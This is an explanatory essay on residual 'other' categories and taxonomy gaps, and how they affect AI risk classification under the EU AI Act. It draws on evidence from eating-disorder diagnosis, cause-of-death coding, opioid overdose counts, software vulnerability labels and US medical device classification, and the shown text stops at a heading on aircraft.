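# Residual categories and taxonomy gaps in AI risk classification

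## Closed lists, catch-all categories and the cases that do not fit

A residual category holds whatever the named categories in a classification scheme do not cover. It may have a label, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", or it may only be implied, like the "minimal risk" tier of a law that lists the dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and does not regulate the rest. According to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), an emotional-support chatbot sold as a wellbeing tool rather than a medical device usually matches none of the high-risk uses listed in the European Union's AI Act. In those cases its maker has none of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, although the Commission, the EU's executive, accepts that such chatbots could harm their users' mental health.

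Laws, AI incident databases and AI developers' own safety frameworks all sort cases into lists of categories. Many of these lists are closed, meaning that they exclude anything they do not name until someone formally amends them. A taxonomy gap exists when no named category describes a kind of case that matters for the scheme's purpose. Many unnamed cases are not gaps because they matter little for that purpose.

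### The four parts of a scheme

A classification scheme with practical effects has a list of categories, a rule for assigning cases, a consequence for each category, and a procedure for revision. The AI Act has all four in writing, so it is a convenient example.

The EU AI Act lists stand-alone high-risk systems in Annex III, which covers eight areas and names specific use cases within each, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Separate provisions ban certain practices and cover AI inside regulated products.

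The rule for assigning cases determines who classifies a system and on what evidence. Under the AI Act, a system's status depends on its intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that this is the use the provider specifies in the information it supplies. The provider therefore makes the first decision, and the evidence is its own instructions, sales material and technical documents. Two nearly identical chatbots can fall under different laws because one is sold to treat depression and the other for company.

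The EU AI Act prohibits some systems, sets mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, imposes disclosure duties on some others, and requires nothing of the rest. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the lowest level as a residual category for all systems not covered by the other levels; for these, the Act only encourages codes of conduct and voluntary compliance. This level is the Act's default tier, the level of scrutiny that applies when no named category does. A catch-all category and a lenient default tier often occur together, but they are separate choices, since a legislature could keep the catch-all category and make the default tier strict.

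Under the revision procedure, the Commission may add a use case to Annex III only if the systems fall within one of its eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the systems already listed, so novelty and public concern are not sufficient grounds.

### How a gap stays open

A classification scheme can fail even when each part works as its designers intended. Suppose a new kind of product appears after the list is drafted, as happened with the AI Act. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that the drafters of 2021 did not anticipate generative AI or the boom in chatbots. A product that matches nothing on the list falls into the residual category, which has few requirements, so nobody has to test it for harm, keep logs or report problems. Few records accumulate. When reviewers consider some years later whether to add an entry, they find hardly any documented harm and leave the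 list unchanged.

| What happens | Part of the scheme that can break the sequence | How |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of case matches no category | The list | Categories describe what a system can do or whom it affects, as well as its field of use |
| The case enters the residual category without examination | The rule for assigning cases | Someone other than the seller checks, or the seller must show evidence of actual use |
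| The case receives little scrutiny and leaves few records | The consequence attached to the residual category | The default tier includes some testing, logging or reporting |
| Reviewers find no ground to amend the list | The procedure for revision | Reviewers must sample unlisted cases and may act on evidence from outside the scheme |

The Commission's first annual review of the list contains an example that fits the last row. Asked about AI systems for independent learning, the Commission concluded that in most cases these do not pose risks comparable to those of listed systems, citing limited empirical evidence and the fact that it had identified no incidents. It may well be right, but an absence of incidents is weaker evidence when the makers have no duty to look for them. The limited evidence cannot be attributed entirely to the default tier, however, because at the time of the review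 the high-risk duties did not yet apply to listed systems either.

Journalists, courts and researchers also collect evidence from outside the scheme, so the sequence is weakest where it assumes that all evidence comes from inside. The main incident database that the Commission consulted draws mostly on media coverage. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of AI companion apps, cites documented harm in urging regulators to add services with a strong potential for forming relationships to Annex III. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a separate law, the KIDS Act, which would impose design duties on AI companions that minors can use (Roeingh, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, 2026). The loop makes correction slower and patchier, but another statute can still close a gap for some of the people affected.

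### Five kinds of misfit, and the forced fit

A case can fail to fit in at least five ways.

- It lies outside every category: no high-risk entry names a self-help chatbot whose maker sells it for wellbeing.
- It lies between two: the proposed KIDS Act separates AI companions from general conversational chatbots, and some products could pass for either.
- It belongs in several at once: a language-model tool for police comes under the AI Act's high-risk list, data protection law and national policing rules.
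- It is the wrong unit: the form asks about one system, while the risk comes from the model beneath many systems, or from a group of agents that each stay within their own limits.
- It changes after classification: a writing assistant gains the power to send emails and make purchases, and keeps the class it had as a text generator.

These cases call for different repairs. A new entry on the list would cover the self-help chatbot but not the group of agents, because the form would still have room for only one system. Doubt about which side of a boundary a system falls on may need no repair. Roeingh observes that the line between companions and general chatbots in the KIDS Act is hard to predict but has little legal significance, because the same duties apply on both sides. Overlap between categories is also tolerable when the duties of each can apply together, as they do for the police tool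 in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), but it distorts the record when a database accepts only one code per event and the coder has to drop the others.

Coders sometimes put a case that matches no named category under the nearest one instead of "other", which is called forced fit. A forced fit is harder to notice than a case under "other" because nothing marks the record as doubtful. The case counts as an ordinary member of its category, so the category's statistics now describe something slightly different. The residual category also stays smaller, which can make the taxonomy seem more complete than it is.

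When people force a case into a category that does not fit, they have reasons that make sense to them. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification in medicine, nursing and government, Bowker and Star (1999) report that doctors filling in death certificates favour certain categories, which vary by region, and that autopsy findings often differ from the code on the form. Where a family will see the certificate, a doctor may record syphilis as heart failure or suicide as a stroke. Bowker and Star also describe an academic who met each year with her psychoanalyst to choose a diagnosis for the insurance form that would look serious to the insurer but would not damage her if it leaked. The two settled on obsessive-compulsive because they thought no academic would suffer for having that diagnosis.

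AI companions are another case that may be forced into an existing category. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) considers an interpretation under which they count as emotion-recognition systems, and so as high-risk. This category may fit companions with emotion-recognition functions, as the Commission also thinks, but it fits others poorly. The surrounding provisions of the Act suggest that its drafters had in mind the remote categorisation of people from their faces and other biometric data, where the worry is bias and discrimination. Classifying a companion this way would give it a risk management system, but its maker might spend the effort on the wrong risk. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* also considers treating companions as general-purpose AI models, which face fewer limitations. This would classify the underlying model instead of the product people talk to.

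### Where the idea comes from

Susan Leigh Star and Geoffrey Bowker made residual categories a subject of study in their own right. In *Sorting Things Out* they define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work. An ideal system would follow consistent principles, its categories would not overlap, and it would cover everything in the world it describes. They found no working system that met these requirements and doubted that any could. Systems are often incomplete for practical reasons. A well-known anomaly may be left out because adding it to the records would be too expensive or politically difficult.

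They also noticed that designers can decide where to put the cases that do not fit. The International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list for recording illness and causes of death, has "not elsewhere classified" entries throughout, but none at the top level. A death that no code describes exactly is therefore still recorded as a particular kind of disease, information that a single large "other" category would lose.

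*Enacting silence* (Star and Bowker, 2007) defines residual categories as those that "cannot be formally represented within a given classification system". A record marked "other" shows that something happened but not what it was.

*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) gives several reasons why things become residual. A designer may have judged them irrelevant, useless or outside the purpose of the form. They may not have been discovered yet, or people may avoid naming them because they are shameful. A respondent may refuse to answer out of fear, or give an answer that the clerk cannot understand. In every case, a thing is residual only relative to some set of questions, and a different question would make it central.

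Star's main example is the early history of AIDS. In the late 1970s, younger men in San Francisco began to develop Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer that doctors knew mainly from elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European heritage. One of the first names for the new condition was gay-related immune deficiency. People who had contracted it through blood transfusions or health care work did not fit that name, and their cases remained unexplained and uncategorised for several years. The new category was so narrow that it created another residual group.

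Cases can also end up in a residual category because they are rare. Star describes how the occupational classification of Australia and New Zealand reserves codes ending in 99 for occupations "not elsewhere classified" and assigns them to jobs that too few people hold. It had 77 such categories. Under that rule, Star remarks, "Prime Minister" becomes an insignificant leftover, and a similar rule in medicine would do the same to rare cases of bubonic plague. A frequency threshold works well for a census but poorly for a risk register, where a single case may be the one that matters.

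People rarely examine a residual category once it exists. In Star's account, they use it as a convenience, like a household junk drawer, so that they can concentrate on their main problem. Exceptions occur when researchers or a social movement focus on the category itself.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a related problem with language. He argued that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they apply plainly to standard cases and become uncertain at the edges. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it excludes an electric toy car. A dictionary cannot settle the question, because the rule-makers had not thought about toy cars and so never decided how to weigh quiet against children's play. Someone has to make that choice when the case arises, but a closed list with a lenient default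 lets everyone avoid it because the default already decides doubtful cases.

### Agentic systems

An agentic system is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, with limited human direction. One told to arrange a business trip might search for flights, write to a hotel, pay with a company card and rebook when a connection fails.

Such systems are hard to classify with a list based on fields of use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that an agent's high-risk status under the AI Act depends on the domain of its application, not on its architecture. Autonomy, access to payment systems and the ability to work for hours without supervision therefore do not by themselves raise an agent's risk tier. This is because the same architecture can book a restaurant or screen job applicants, and only the screening affects somebody's livelihood. But an agent for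 general errands has no single domain, may acquire tools after its maker has classified it, and may work alongside agents from other suppliers, so it can fail to fit in several of the ways above at once.

### The case for a short list

There are good arguments for keeping lists short and the catch-all large. Nobody can name everything in advance, and very long lists become unusable. The original International Classification of Diseases had some 200 diseases because no more would fit on the census sheets of the time. By 1927, Bowker and Star report, a manual on simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which could combine in 34 million ways on a certificate; complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Star sympathizes with those in the residual category but treats some version of it as unavoidable.

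Most AI uses left off a list of dangerous ones are harmless. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, states that most AI systems pose limited to no risk. When the Commission asked for views on Annex III, around a fifth of respondents suggested additions or questioned whether the annex needed new areas. The proposals included certain systems for livestock farming and systems that give public-interest broadcasts suitable visibility online. The Commission found neither comparable in risk to the uses already in the annex. If every such suggestion were added, supervisors would have less time for the systems that decide on loans and jobs.

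A closed list also offers legal certainty. A small firm can read it and work out whether its system is covered before spending money on development. An open test, such as "any system that may seriously affect a person", would leave the firm unsure, and authorities in different countries could reach different answers.

These are strong reasons to have a residual category and leave most systems in it, but weaker reasons to collect no information about those systems. Most unlisted systems are harmless, but that describes the average, which can hide rare serious cases like Star's plague case. A legislature could keep its list short and still require makers of unlisted systems to report serious harm. Whether that duty would be worth imposing depends on how many unlisted systems cause such harm.

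## What catch-all codes hide: evidence from medicine and software security

Star observed that people rarely look inside a residual category. Psychiatrists, epidemiologists and software security researchers have, and their results give some idea of how much serious harm such a category can contain. The same records help explain why a catch-all code grows, and whether a new category would shrink it depends on the reason.

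### Eating disorders that were neither anorexia nor bulimia

DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, named two eating disorders, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa. Every other clinically serious eating disorder was classed as "eating disorder not otherwise specified", or EDNOS. The diagnosis required no particular symptom. A clinician first decided that the patient had a clinically serious eating disorder and then ruled out the two named ones.

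Catch-all categories are supposed to hold a small remainder. In *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, Fairburn and Bohn (2005) combined four samples of adult outpatients, 675 people in all. EDNOS, or "eating disorder not otherwise specified", was the most common diagnosis in every sample. It accounted for 50.3% to 70.5% of cases, with a weighted average of 60.0%, compared with 25.5% for bulimia and 14.5% for anorexia. These people had sought treatment and a clinician had confirmed that they had an eating disorder, so lax diagnosis does not explain the figure.

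Three studies then used a standard interview, the Eating Disorder Examination, to compare EDNOS patients with patients who had anorexia or bulimia. They found that the groups shared the same behaviour and attitudes to a similar degree. Fairburn and Bohn's own data showed that EDNOS patients had also been ill for about as long and were about as impaired, especially compared with bulimia patients. Some EDNOS patients had narrowly missed a threshold, for example by weighing slightly too much for anorexia. Most were what Fairburn and Bohn call "mixed" cases, who combined features of both disorders in a way that neither definition covered.

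Mortality is a more objective measure of severity. The review *Epidemiology of Eating Disorders* gives a standardised mortality ratio (observed deaths divided by the deaths expected in the general population) of 1.92 for EDNOS and 1.93 for bulimia. *Incidence, prevalence and mortality of anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa* gives a much higher ratio for anorexia, 5.9. Bulimia is itself a serious illness, though. The first review also describes a study by Crow and colleagues (2009) of 1,885 patients at one outpatient clinic, in which 35 of the 906 people with bulimia (3.9%) had died after an average of almost 19 years.

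The gap in mortality between EDNOS and bulimia was wider in English health records. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders* reports death rates of 3.49 times that of the comparison group for anorexia, 2.11 times for EDNOS and 1.20 times for bulimia. The bulimia rate was not clearly higher than the comparison group's. Some EDNOS patients may have been in the early stages of anorexia, which could explain part of their excess mortality.

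Fairburn and Bohn found no research on treating patients with "eating disorder not otherwise specified" (EDNOS), apart from a small subgroup with binge eating disorder. They suspected that the label was part of the reason, because they had the impression that funding bodies did not see "not otherwise specified" diagnoses as a priority. Some countries also restricted treatment or reimbursement for these diagnoses.

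The next edition, DSM-5 (2013), lowered the thresholds for anorexia and bulimia and made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis, as *Clinical characteristics and distinctiveness of DSM-5 eating disorder diagnoses* explains. Researchers could measure the effect by applying both sets of criteria to the same patients. In a clinical sample from Victoria, Australia, *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5* found a 23.5% reduction in the residual diagnosis and a 25.2% increase in anorexia diagnoses. Most of the patients who changed diagnosis did so because anorexia no longer required that menstruation had stopped. Clinical samples from America, Portugal, Sweden and Japan showed reductions in the residual diagnosis of 17.0% to 22.1%.

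A sizeable residual category therefore remained, much as Fairburn and Bohn had expected, because lower thresholds pick up near misses but leave most mixed cases in the residual category. DSM-5 also listed examples within the category, such as purging disorder and night eating syndrome, but these did not cover everyone. In a small sample of people with obesity, *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns* found 21 residual cases under DSM-5, seven of which matched none of the listed examples. One person met all the criteria for binge eating disorder except that the eating lasted four hours instead of two.

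Redrawing a category also makes it hard to compare statistics from before and after the change. *Feeding and eating disorders in the DSM-5 era* describes a study of 2,825 women in which the lifetime prevalence of anorexia rose from 2.2% to 3.6% when the researchers recoded the same women under the DSM-5 criteria.

### Deaths without a usable cause

Mortality statistics assign each death one underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events. Many death certificates give something else, and epidemiologists call the resulting entries "garbage codes". Murray and Lopez introduced the term in 1996, according to *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data*. Some garbage codes are vague, such as "ill-defined cancer site". Others are symptoms, conditions that cannot be underlying causes, such as senility, or late stages of another condition.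 Sepsis, for example, can follow malaria, diabetes or a road injury. Sepsis and heart failure are real diagnoses with their own codes, so a count of only the entries marked "other" or "unspecified" would miss them.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates health loss around the world, sorts these codes into four classes. A code in the vaguest class could stand for an infection, a chronic disease or an injury, while one in the narrowest, such as "unspecified stroke", leaves only a few subtypes open (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021, *Public health utility of cause of death data*). The two vaguest classes accounted for 16.9% of registered deaths between 1980 and 2019. Their yearly share stayed between 13.5% and 18.4%, but in 2015 it ranged from 3.7% to 67.3% across places. Judging by the study's other figures, all four classes together account for about 29% of deaths.

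The study then moves each of these deaths to a plausible underlying cause. For sepsis it uses certificates that list several conditions. A model estimates *f*, the fraction of deaths from each underlying cause in which sepsis also appears, and multiplies it by *D*, the total deaths from that cause. The share of sepsis-coded deaths that goes to cause *c* is then

*f*<sub>c</sub> × *D*<sub>c</sub> ÷ (the sum of *f* × *D* over all causes).

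Suppose sepsis appears in 20% of 1,000 pneumonia deaths and 5% of 2,000 diabetes deaths, and has no other underlying cause. That is 200 pneumonia deaths and 100 diabetes deaths, so Johnson and colleagues would reassign two thirds of the deaths coded to sepsis to pneumonia and one third to diabetes. They make this calculation separately by age group, sex, place and year.

For 32.2% of garbage-coded deaths, the researchers estimate the proportions from certificates that list several conditions. This method cannot work for "unspecified stroke", because no doctor writes both the vague term and the precise one on the same certificate. Instead, they use the fact that the precise subtypes are recorded more often as the vague code falls out of use. For the largest group, 39.6%, they use the distribution of deaths that already have valid codes. This assumes that every plausible cause is equally likely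 to end up under a garbage code, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

The corrections moved ischaemic stroke from 31st to second among causes of death in Brazil in 2015, and opioid use disorders from 141st to 16th in the United States, although these rankings also include some adjustments for misdiagnosis.

It is harder to say how far to trust the new rankings. *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data* reassigns 25% of heart failure deaths to ischaemic heart disease, whereas an earlier model suggested reassigning 100% for men over 50 in developed countries. The sepsis calculation is also partly circular, because *D* comes from the study's own earlier estimates. Occasionally, almost all the deaths under a garbage code share one underlying cause, and the correction is easy. Chronic pulmonary heart disease, for example, was the code for 6.43% of deaths in *Mortality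 trends for ischemic heart disease in China*. In 96% of deaths from this condition in China, it had developed from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

A new code would have done little to make the records of most of these deaths more precise. The classification already has entries for the subtypes of stroke, but a doctor needs a CT scanner to tell them apart. Johnson and colleagues report that training did help, and that death certificates improved markedly in places in the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Peru after doctors and instructors took courses in filling them in.

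### Overdoses with no drug named

American overdose statistics show that a catch-all code can hide which drugs are involved in an epidemic while it is under way. Ruhm (2016), in *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, found that about a quarter of overdose death certificates named no specific drug. In 2012, narcotics appeared on 78.3% of overdose death certificates in states that nearly always named a drug, and on 41.1% in states that often did not.

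The states might also have differed in actual drug use, so Ruhm modeled whether each death certificate would mention a given drug. The model used the person's age, sex, education and other characteristics, and the share of overdoses for which the county named any drug. Setting that share to 100% everywhere raised the count of 2012 deaths involving opioid painkillers from 16,007 to 22,534. In a 2018 paper, Ruhm estimated about 39,999 opioid deaths in 2015, compared with the official count of 33,091, and found corrected figures 20% to 35% above the reported ones in every year since 1999.

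Boslett, Denham and Hill used another method, comparing unclassified overdoses with known opioid deaths by the other conditions listed on the death certificate, such as chronic pain. SciTechDaily's *Opioid Crisis May Be Far Worse Than We Thought* (2020) reports their estimate that almost 72% of the unclassified deaths involved opioids, or 99,160 additional deaths between 1999 and 2016. The undercount also varied by state. Pennsylvania's total rose from 12,374 to 26,586, which moved the state from fifteenth to sixth in deaths per head in 2016. A national correction factor would have hidden this variation, which matters because governments allocate treatment money by place.

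The exact number remains uncertain. Buchanich and colleagues assumed that opioids were as common among unspecified accidental overdoses as among specified ones and estimated about 70,000 missing opioid deaths for 1999 to 2015, according to *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose*. *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA* excludes unspecified drugs from its main opioid count, on the grounds that there is no evidence that most of them were opioids. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 72% figure, although the figure was inferred from a model rather than from toxicology results.

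Most of these certificates lacked information because toxicology takes time and money, some states elect coroners who need no forensic training, and families may not want an opioid on the record. The classification also has a gap. Peppin, Coleman and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong* that it gives opium, heroin and methadone their own codes but groups nearly all other identified opioids under two codes, so a coroner who finds illicit fentanyl in the blood has no code that specifically identifies it.

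### Software flaws marked "Other"

Publicly known security flaws in software receive a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, adds details, including the type of programming weakness that caused the flaw. NVD analysts choose the type from a subset of a long list that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The subset originally had 19 types, and NVD enlarged it considerably in July 2016.

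In *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases*, Şimşek, Xia and colleagues (2025) count 130 weakness types in the subset and more than 940 in the full list. Analysts use "Other" when nothing in the subset fits and "noinfo" when the report does not give the cause. These two codes separate missing categories from missing information, which the single EDNOS code did not do.

Of more than 280,000 software flaws on record in December 2024, 10.8% had the label "Other", 10% had "noinfo" and 18.4% had a blank type field. Şimşek and colleagues also report that 15% to 30% of each year's flaws lacked a valid type between 2008 and 2024. Those yearly figures look too low to produce the overall share of 39.2%, so the true share is less certain than the decimal suggests. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts* shows that the two placeholder labels have become much less common in recent years,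 which would look like an improvement to anyone tracking only those labels, but that blank fields increased sharply in 2024.

The blanks reflect NIST's workload. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to a NIST announcement quoted in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth, who told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there." In April 2026 NIST decided to analyse only priority flaws and mark the others "Not Scheduled". It gave its backlog from before March 2026 the same label (NIST, 2026). The label describes the analysts' capacity and gives no information about the type of flaw.

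Updating a record did not always move it out of a catch-all category. Şimşek and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2024, "noinfo" was the second most frequent label that analysts newly assigned, and about 4,000 updates changed a record to "noinfo". They argue that the full list certainly contains a good match for the flaws under both "noinfo" and "Other". This is plausible for "Other", but a longer list does not help analysts classify a flaw when the report omits its cause.

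Specific labels can also be wrong. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, had an AI system read the advisory, the fix and the code for 15,556 flaws in open-source software and compare its classification with the one in the National Vulnerability Database. The two agreed exactly in 49.7% of cases. Another 31.4% of the database's labels were defensible alternatives, often broader or narrower than the system's choice, and in 15.3% of cases the system was wrong. The remaining 3.6%, or 564 labels, appeared to contradict the evidence, and the researchers confirmed 434 of these by hand. In one, a program reused a number that its encryption method requires to be unique, but the label was "exposure of sensitive information", which is a consequence of that mistake.

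Over 16% of the labels in the audit were types that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labelling flaws, mostly because they are too general. These labels fill the field without identifying the cause, so they work much like an "Other" category that isn't marked as one. Every flaw in the audit had a public fix that the person assigning the label could consult, so labels for less well-documented flaws may be worse.

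There is little evidence that overwork explains the errors as well as the blanks. Nong and colleagues report more contradictory labels since 2017 and 2018, but the share was 6.1% in 2019 and 3.1% in 2026, so it did not rise with submissions. Accuracy varied most with the organisation that assigned the label, which may be because organisations have different labelling habits or handle different kinds of flaw.

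### Three causes of a large residual category

A residual category can be large because the taxonomy lacks a needed category, the record lacks information, or coders choose it to save effort, and each cause needs a different fix.

| Cause | Examples | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Missing category | Mixed eating disorders; fentanyl deaths; some flaws under "Other" | A new category, or a wider definition of an old one |
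| Missing information | Overdoses without toxicology; strokes without a scan; flaws under "noinfo" | Tests, fuller reports, access to the evidence |
| Saved effort | Blank fields; very general labels | More time, training, automated suggestions |

Adding a category fixes the problem only when a category is missing. In the other two cases, a longer list may make things worse, because coders have more entries to search and need more facts to choose between them.

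A second coder can help separate the causes. If they find a suitable category using the same list and record, the first coder was probably saving effort or lacked training. If the case can be classified only after further investigation, information was missing. If all the facts are known and no category fits, the list has a gap. A single code can include cases of all three kinds, as it probably does in the overdose records.

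Automation mostly reduces the effort of labelling. The system that Nong and colleagues built takes about a minute and costs about seven cents per flaw, and it chose the correct type for 85 of 100 flaws whose labels the researchers had checked. That is fast and cheap enough that a backlog is no longer a good reason to leave records unlabelled, although someone still has to check the doubtful ones.

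### What carries over to AI

The EDNOS findings only partly apply to AI. Clinicians had already judged every EDNOS patient to be seriously ill before choosing the residual code, so the group's high mortality is less surprising than it first seems. A law that lists high-risk uses has no such first step, because the list itself determines which systems count as high-risk. There is therefore no reason to expect unlisted AI systems to be as serious a group as EDNOS patients. The comparison is closer for AI incident databases, where something has usually gone wrong before a case is entered. Under DSM-IV, clinicians also judged how serious a case was separately from what kind it was, a useful step that a closed list leaves out.

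Statistical redistribution will be difficult to apply to AI failures. It uses a large number of well-documented deaths to infer the causes of the others, and new kinds of AI failure have no such reference group. If the documented cases come mainly from chatbots, they are a poor guide to the cause of an unspecified failure in an agentic system.

Diseases also change more slowly than AI products. Nineteen years passed between DSM-IV and DSM-5, but the illnesses had stayed similar enough for researchers to apply the new criteria to old patients. Software security changes at a pace closer to AI's. A subset of its weakness types was last revised in 2019, and the number of reports is growing rapidly. Even so, in 2026 Nong and colleagues could still examine the code behind a flaw from 2017. An AI provider can replace the model behind a service overnight, and unless someone has kept the old version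 or detailed logs, later researchers will have only the original incident report to recode.

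## What happens by default to an unlisted product: evidence from other regulated fields

The law assigns a default treatment to a product that fits no category, whereas a software flaw that fits none just gets a vague label. Lawmakers have chosen very different defaults. American law puts a new type of medical device in the strictest class until its maker shows that it belongs in a lower one. International banking rules can require banks to hold less capital for a loan to an unrated company than for one to a company with a bad credit rating. Both kinds of default have existed for decades, long enough to see their drawbacks and how companies respond.

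### New types of medical device start in the top class

The United States sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, the basic rules that cover every device. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness, including clinical investigations where appropriate.

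Under section 513(f)(1) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, found in the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 is in class III by default unless it is substantially equivalent to a device of an existing type or the FDA has moved it to a lower class. This default applies regardless of how dangerous the device is, so a new type of thermometer and a new type of heart pump start in the same class. By contrast, when the FDA itself classifies a device about which it has too little information, it uses class III only if the device supports life, is important for preventing ill health or may pose an unreasonable risk. Otherwise it puts the device in class I.

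In 1997 Congress created the De Novo request, which allows devices of low to moderate risk to be moved from class III, the highest risk class, to a lower one. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* sets out the steps.

1. The maker concludes that no device on the market could serve as a basis for comparison, or the FDA tells it so after rejecting a claim of equivalence.
2. The maker proposes class I or II and explains why the controls of that class would make the device safe and effective. For class II it also drafts the special controls.
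3. The FDA screens the file for completeness within 15 days, checks that no existing device type covers the product, and weighs its benefits against its risks. If it needs more information it stops the clock, and the maker has 180 days to reply.
4. If the FDA grants the request, it writes a new classification regulation, publishes its reasons, and allows the maker to sell the device. If it declines, the device stays in class III and the maker must gather more data or apply for premarket approval.

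A successful request settles one case and adds a category to the list. The maker also has to produce the evidence before selling the product.

Few companies used the De Novo route in its first 15 years. A maker first had to file a 510(k), which claims equivalence to an existing device, and wait for the FDA to reject it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Facilitating Medical Device Innovation* (2012) cites an Institute of Medicine count of 119 petitions between 1998 and 2009, and reports that approval took more than 250 days on average in every year from 2005 to 2009. In 2012 Congress let makers apply directly. *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) counts 374 devices that came to market through De Novo up to August 2023, with at most ten a year before the reform and more than 20 in every year from 2013 to 2022. The FDA's 2017 guidance probably helped too, since the yearly count peaked at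 40 that year.

Review times fell sharply and then partly rose again. According to FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), requests from fiscal year 2009 took 651 days on average and those from 2013 took 186. The average rose to 369 days for 2021 and fell to 240 for 2024. To make the years comparable, the FDA averages only about the first 80% of each year's requests to receive a decision. FDA's *Progress in Achieving Our Vision of Patients First* gives a higher figure for 2009, 770 days, but also reports a fall of about two thirds by 2014. In recent years, makers have spent about half of the total time answering the FDA's questions.

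Readers can compare the De Novo route with its two alternatives using the quarterly update, FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, and the fee schedule in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

| Route | Submissions, fiscal 2025 | Average days to decision, fiscal 2023 submissions | Standard fee, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), equivalent to an existing device | 4,151 | 127 | $28,653 |
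| De Novo, new type of low or moderate risk | 69 | 270 | $191,020 |
| Premarket approval, class III | 90 | 302 | $636,732 |

De Novo fees are less than a third of those for premarket approval, and small businesses pay a quarter of the standard fee on any route. De Novo saves only about a month, so its main advantage over premarket approval must lie in the evidence it requires. Of the 72 De Novo requests from fiscal 2024 that the FDA accepted for review, it granted 29 and declined 18, and the other 25 were withdrawn or deleted. The FDA's radiology office cleared 411 of the 455 510(k)s it accepted from the same year. Some of the failed De Novo devices may well have been unsafe or badly tested, so the low success rate does not show that the default is too strict. The tables also omit any harmless devices that companies never developed because of the default.

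The first company to bring a new type of device to market bears most of the cost. Its competitors can then cite the new device in a 510(k), which is faster and often needs no clinical data. The first company gets no period of exclusivity. Apple, for example, needed a De Novo request for its watch's electrocardiogram app because comparable devices were available only on prescription. Aboy and colleagues found five later 510(k) clearances in the category, three for Apple and one each for Samsung and Fitbit. They warn that this could discourage companies from going first.

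If new products are put in a strict category by default, ordinary companies need an affordable way to move them to a less strict one. The 2012 reform let companies start one procedure without first failing another, while keeping the same safety standard. The number of successful devices at least doubled within about a year.

### New devices that pass as old ones

Most devices never enter class III, because their makers argue that they are not new. Of the more than 155,000 devices that the FDA has approved or cleared since 1976, about 99% went through the 510(k) route. In fiscal 2025, 510(k) notifications outnumbered De Novo requests 60 to 1.

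To clear a device this way, the FDA compares it with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. If the characteristics differ, the maker's information must demonstrate that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one, and the differences must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". Most of the 4,151 notifications in 2025 were probably for modest variations on familiar products, which is what the route is for. But the count doesn't show how many contained something significantly new, because each maker had a reason to play down the novelty. The strict default made the equivalence route more attractive because, as Aboy and colleagues explain, an honest claim of novelty could send even a low-risk device into premarket approval before De Novo became practical.

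The intended use depends largely on the seller's own words, as the intended purpose does under the EU AI Act. The FDA must judge it from the proposed labelling. As a partial check, a senior FDA official can require the label to address a different use if people are reasonably likely to use the device that way and doing so could cause harm.

Small differences can also add up. Even if each device closely resembles the one before it, the third may have little in common with the first. Each device is compared only with its predicate, which may itself have reached the market without a clinical trial. A maker can also cite several predicates (2.6 on average, according to a study that Aboy and colleagues cite) to support a combination that nobody has tested as a whole.

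Some predicates have poor safety records. The U.S. Code bars a device from serving as a predicate if the FDA initiated its removal from the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. A device that its own maker withdrew can still serve as one.

DePuy's ASR hip implant, in which a metal ball moved against a metal cup, reached American patients through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 by 2010, when DePuy recalled it worldwide after British registry data showed that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The case shows that a long line of similar products is a poor substitute for testing the new combination. One failure is not enough to estimate how often equivalence misleads reviewers, and devices with full premarket approval fail too.

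### Aircraft: new rules for the new feature

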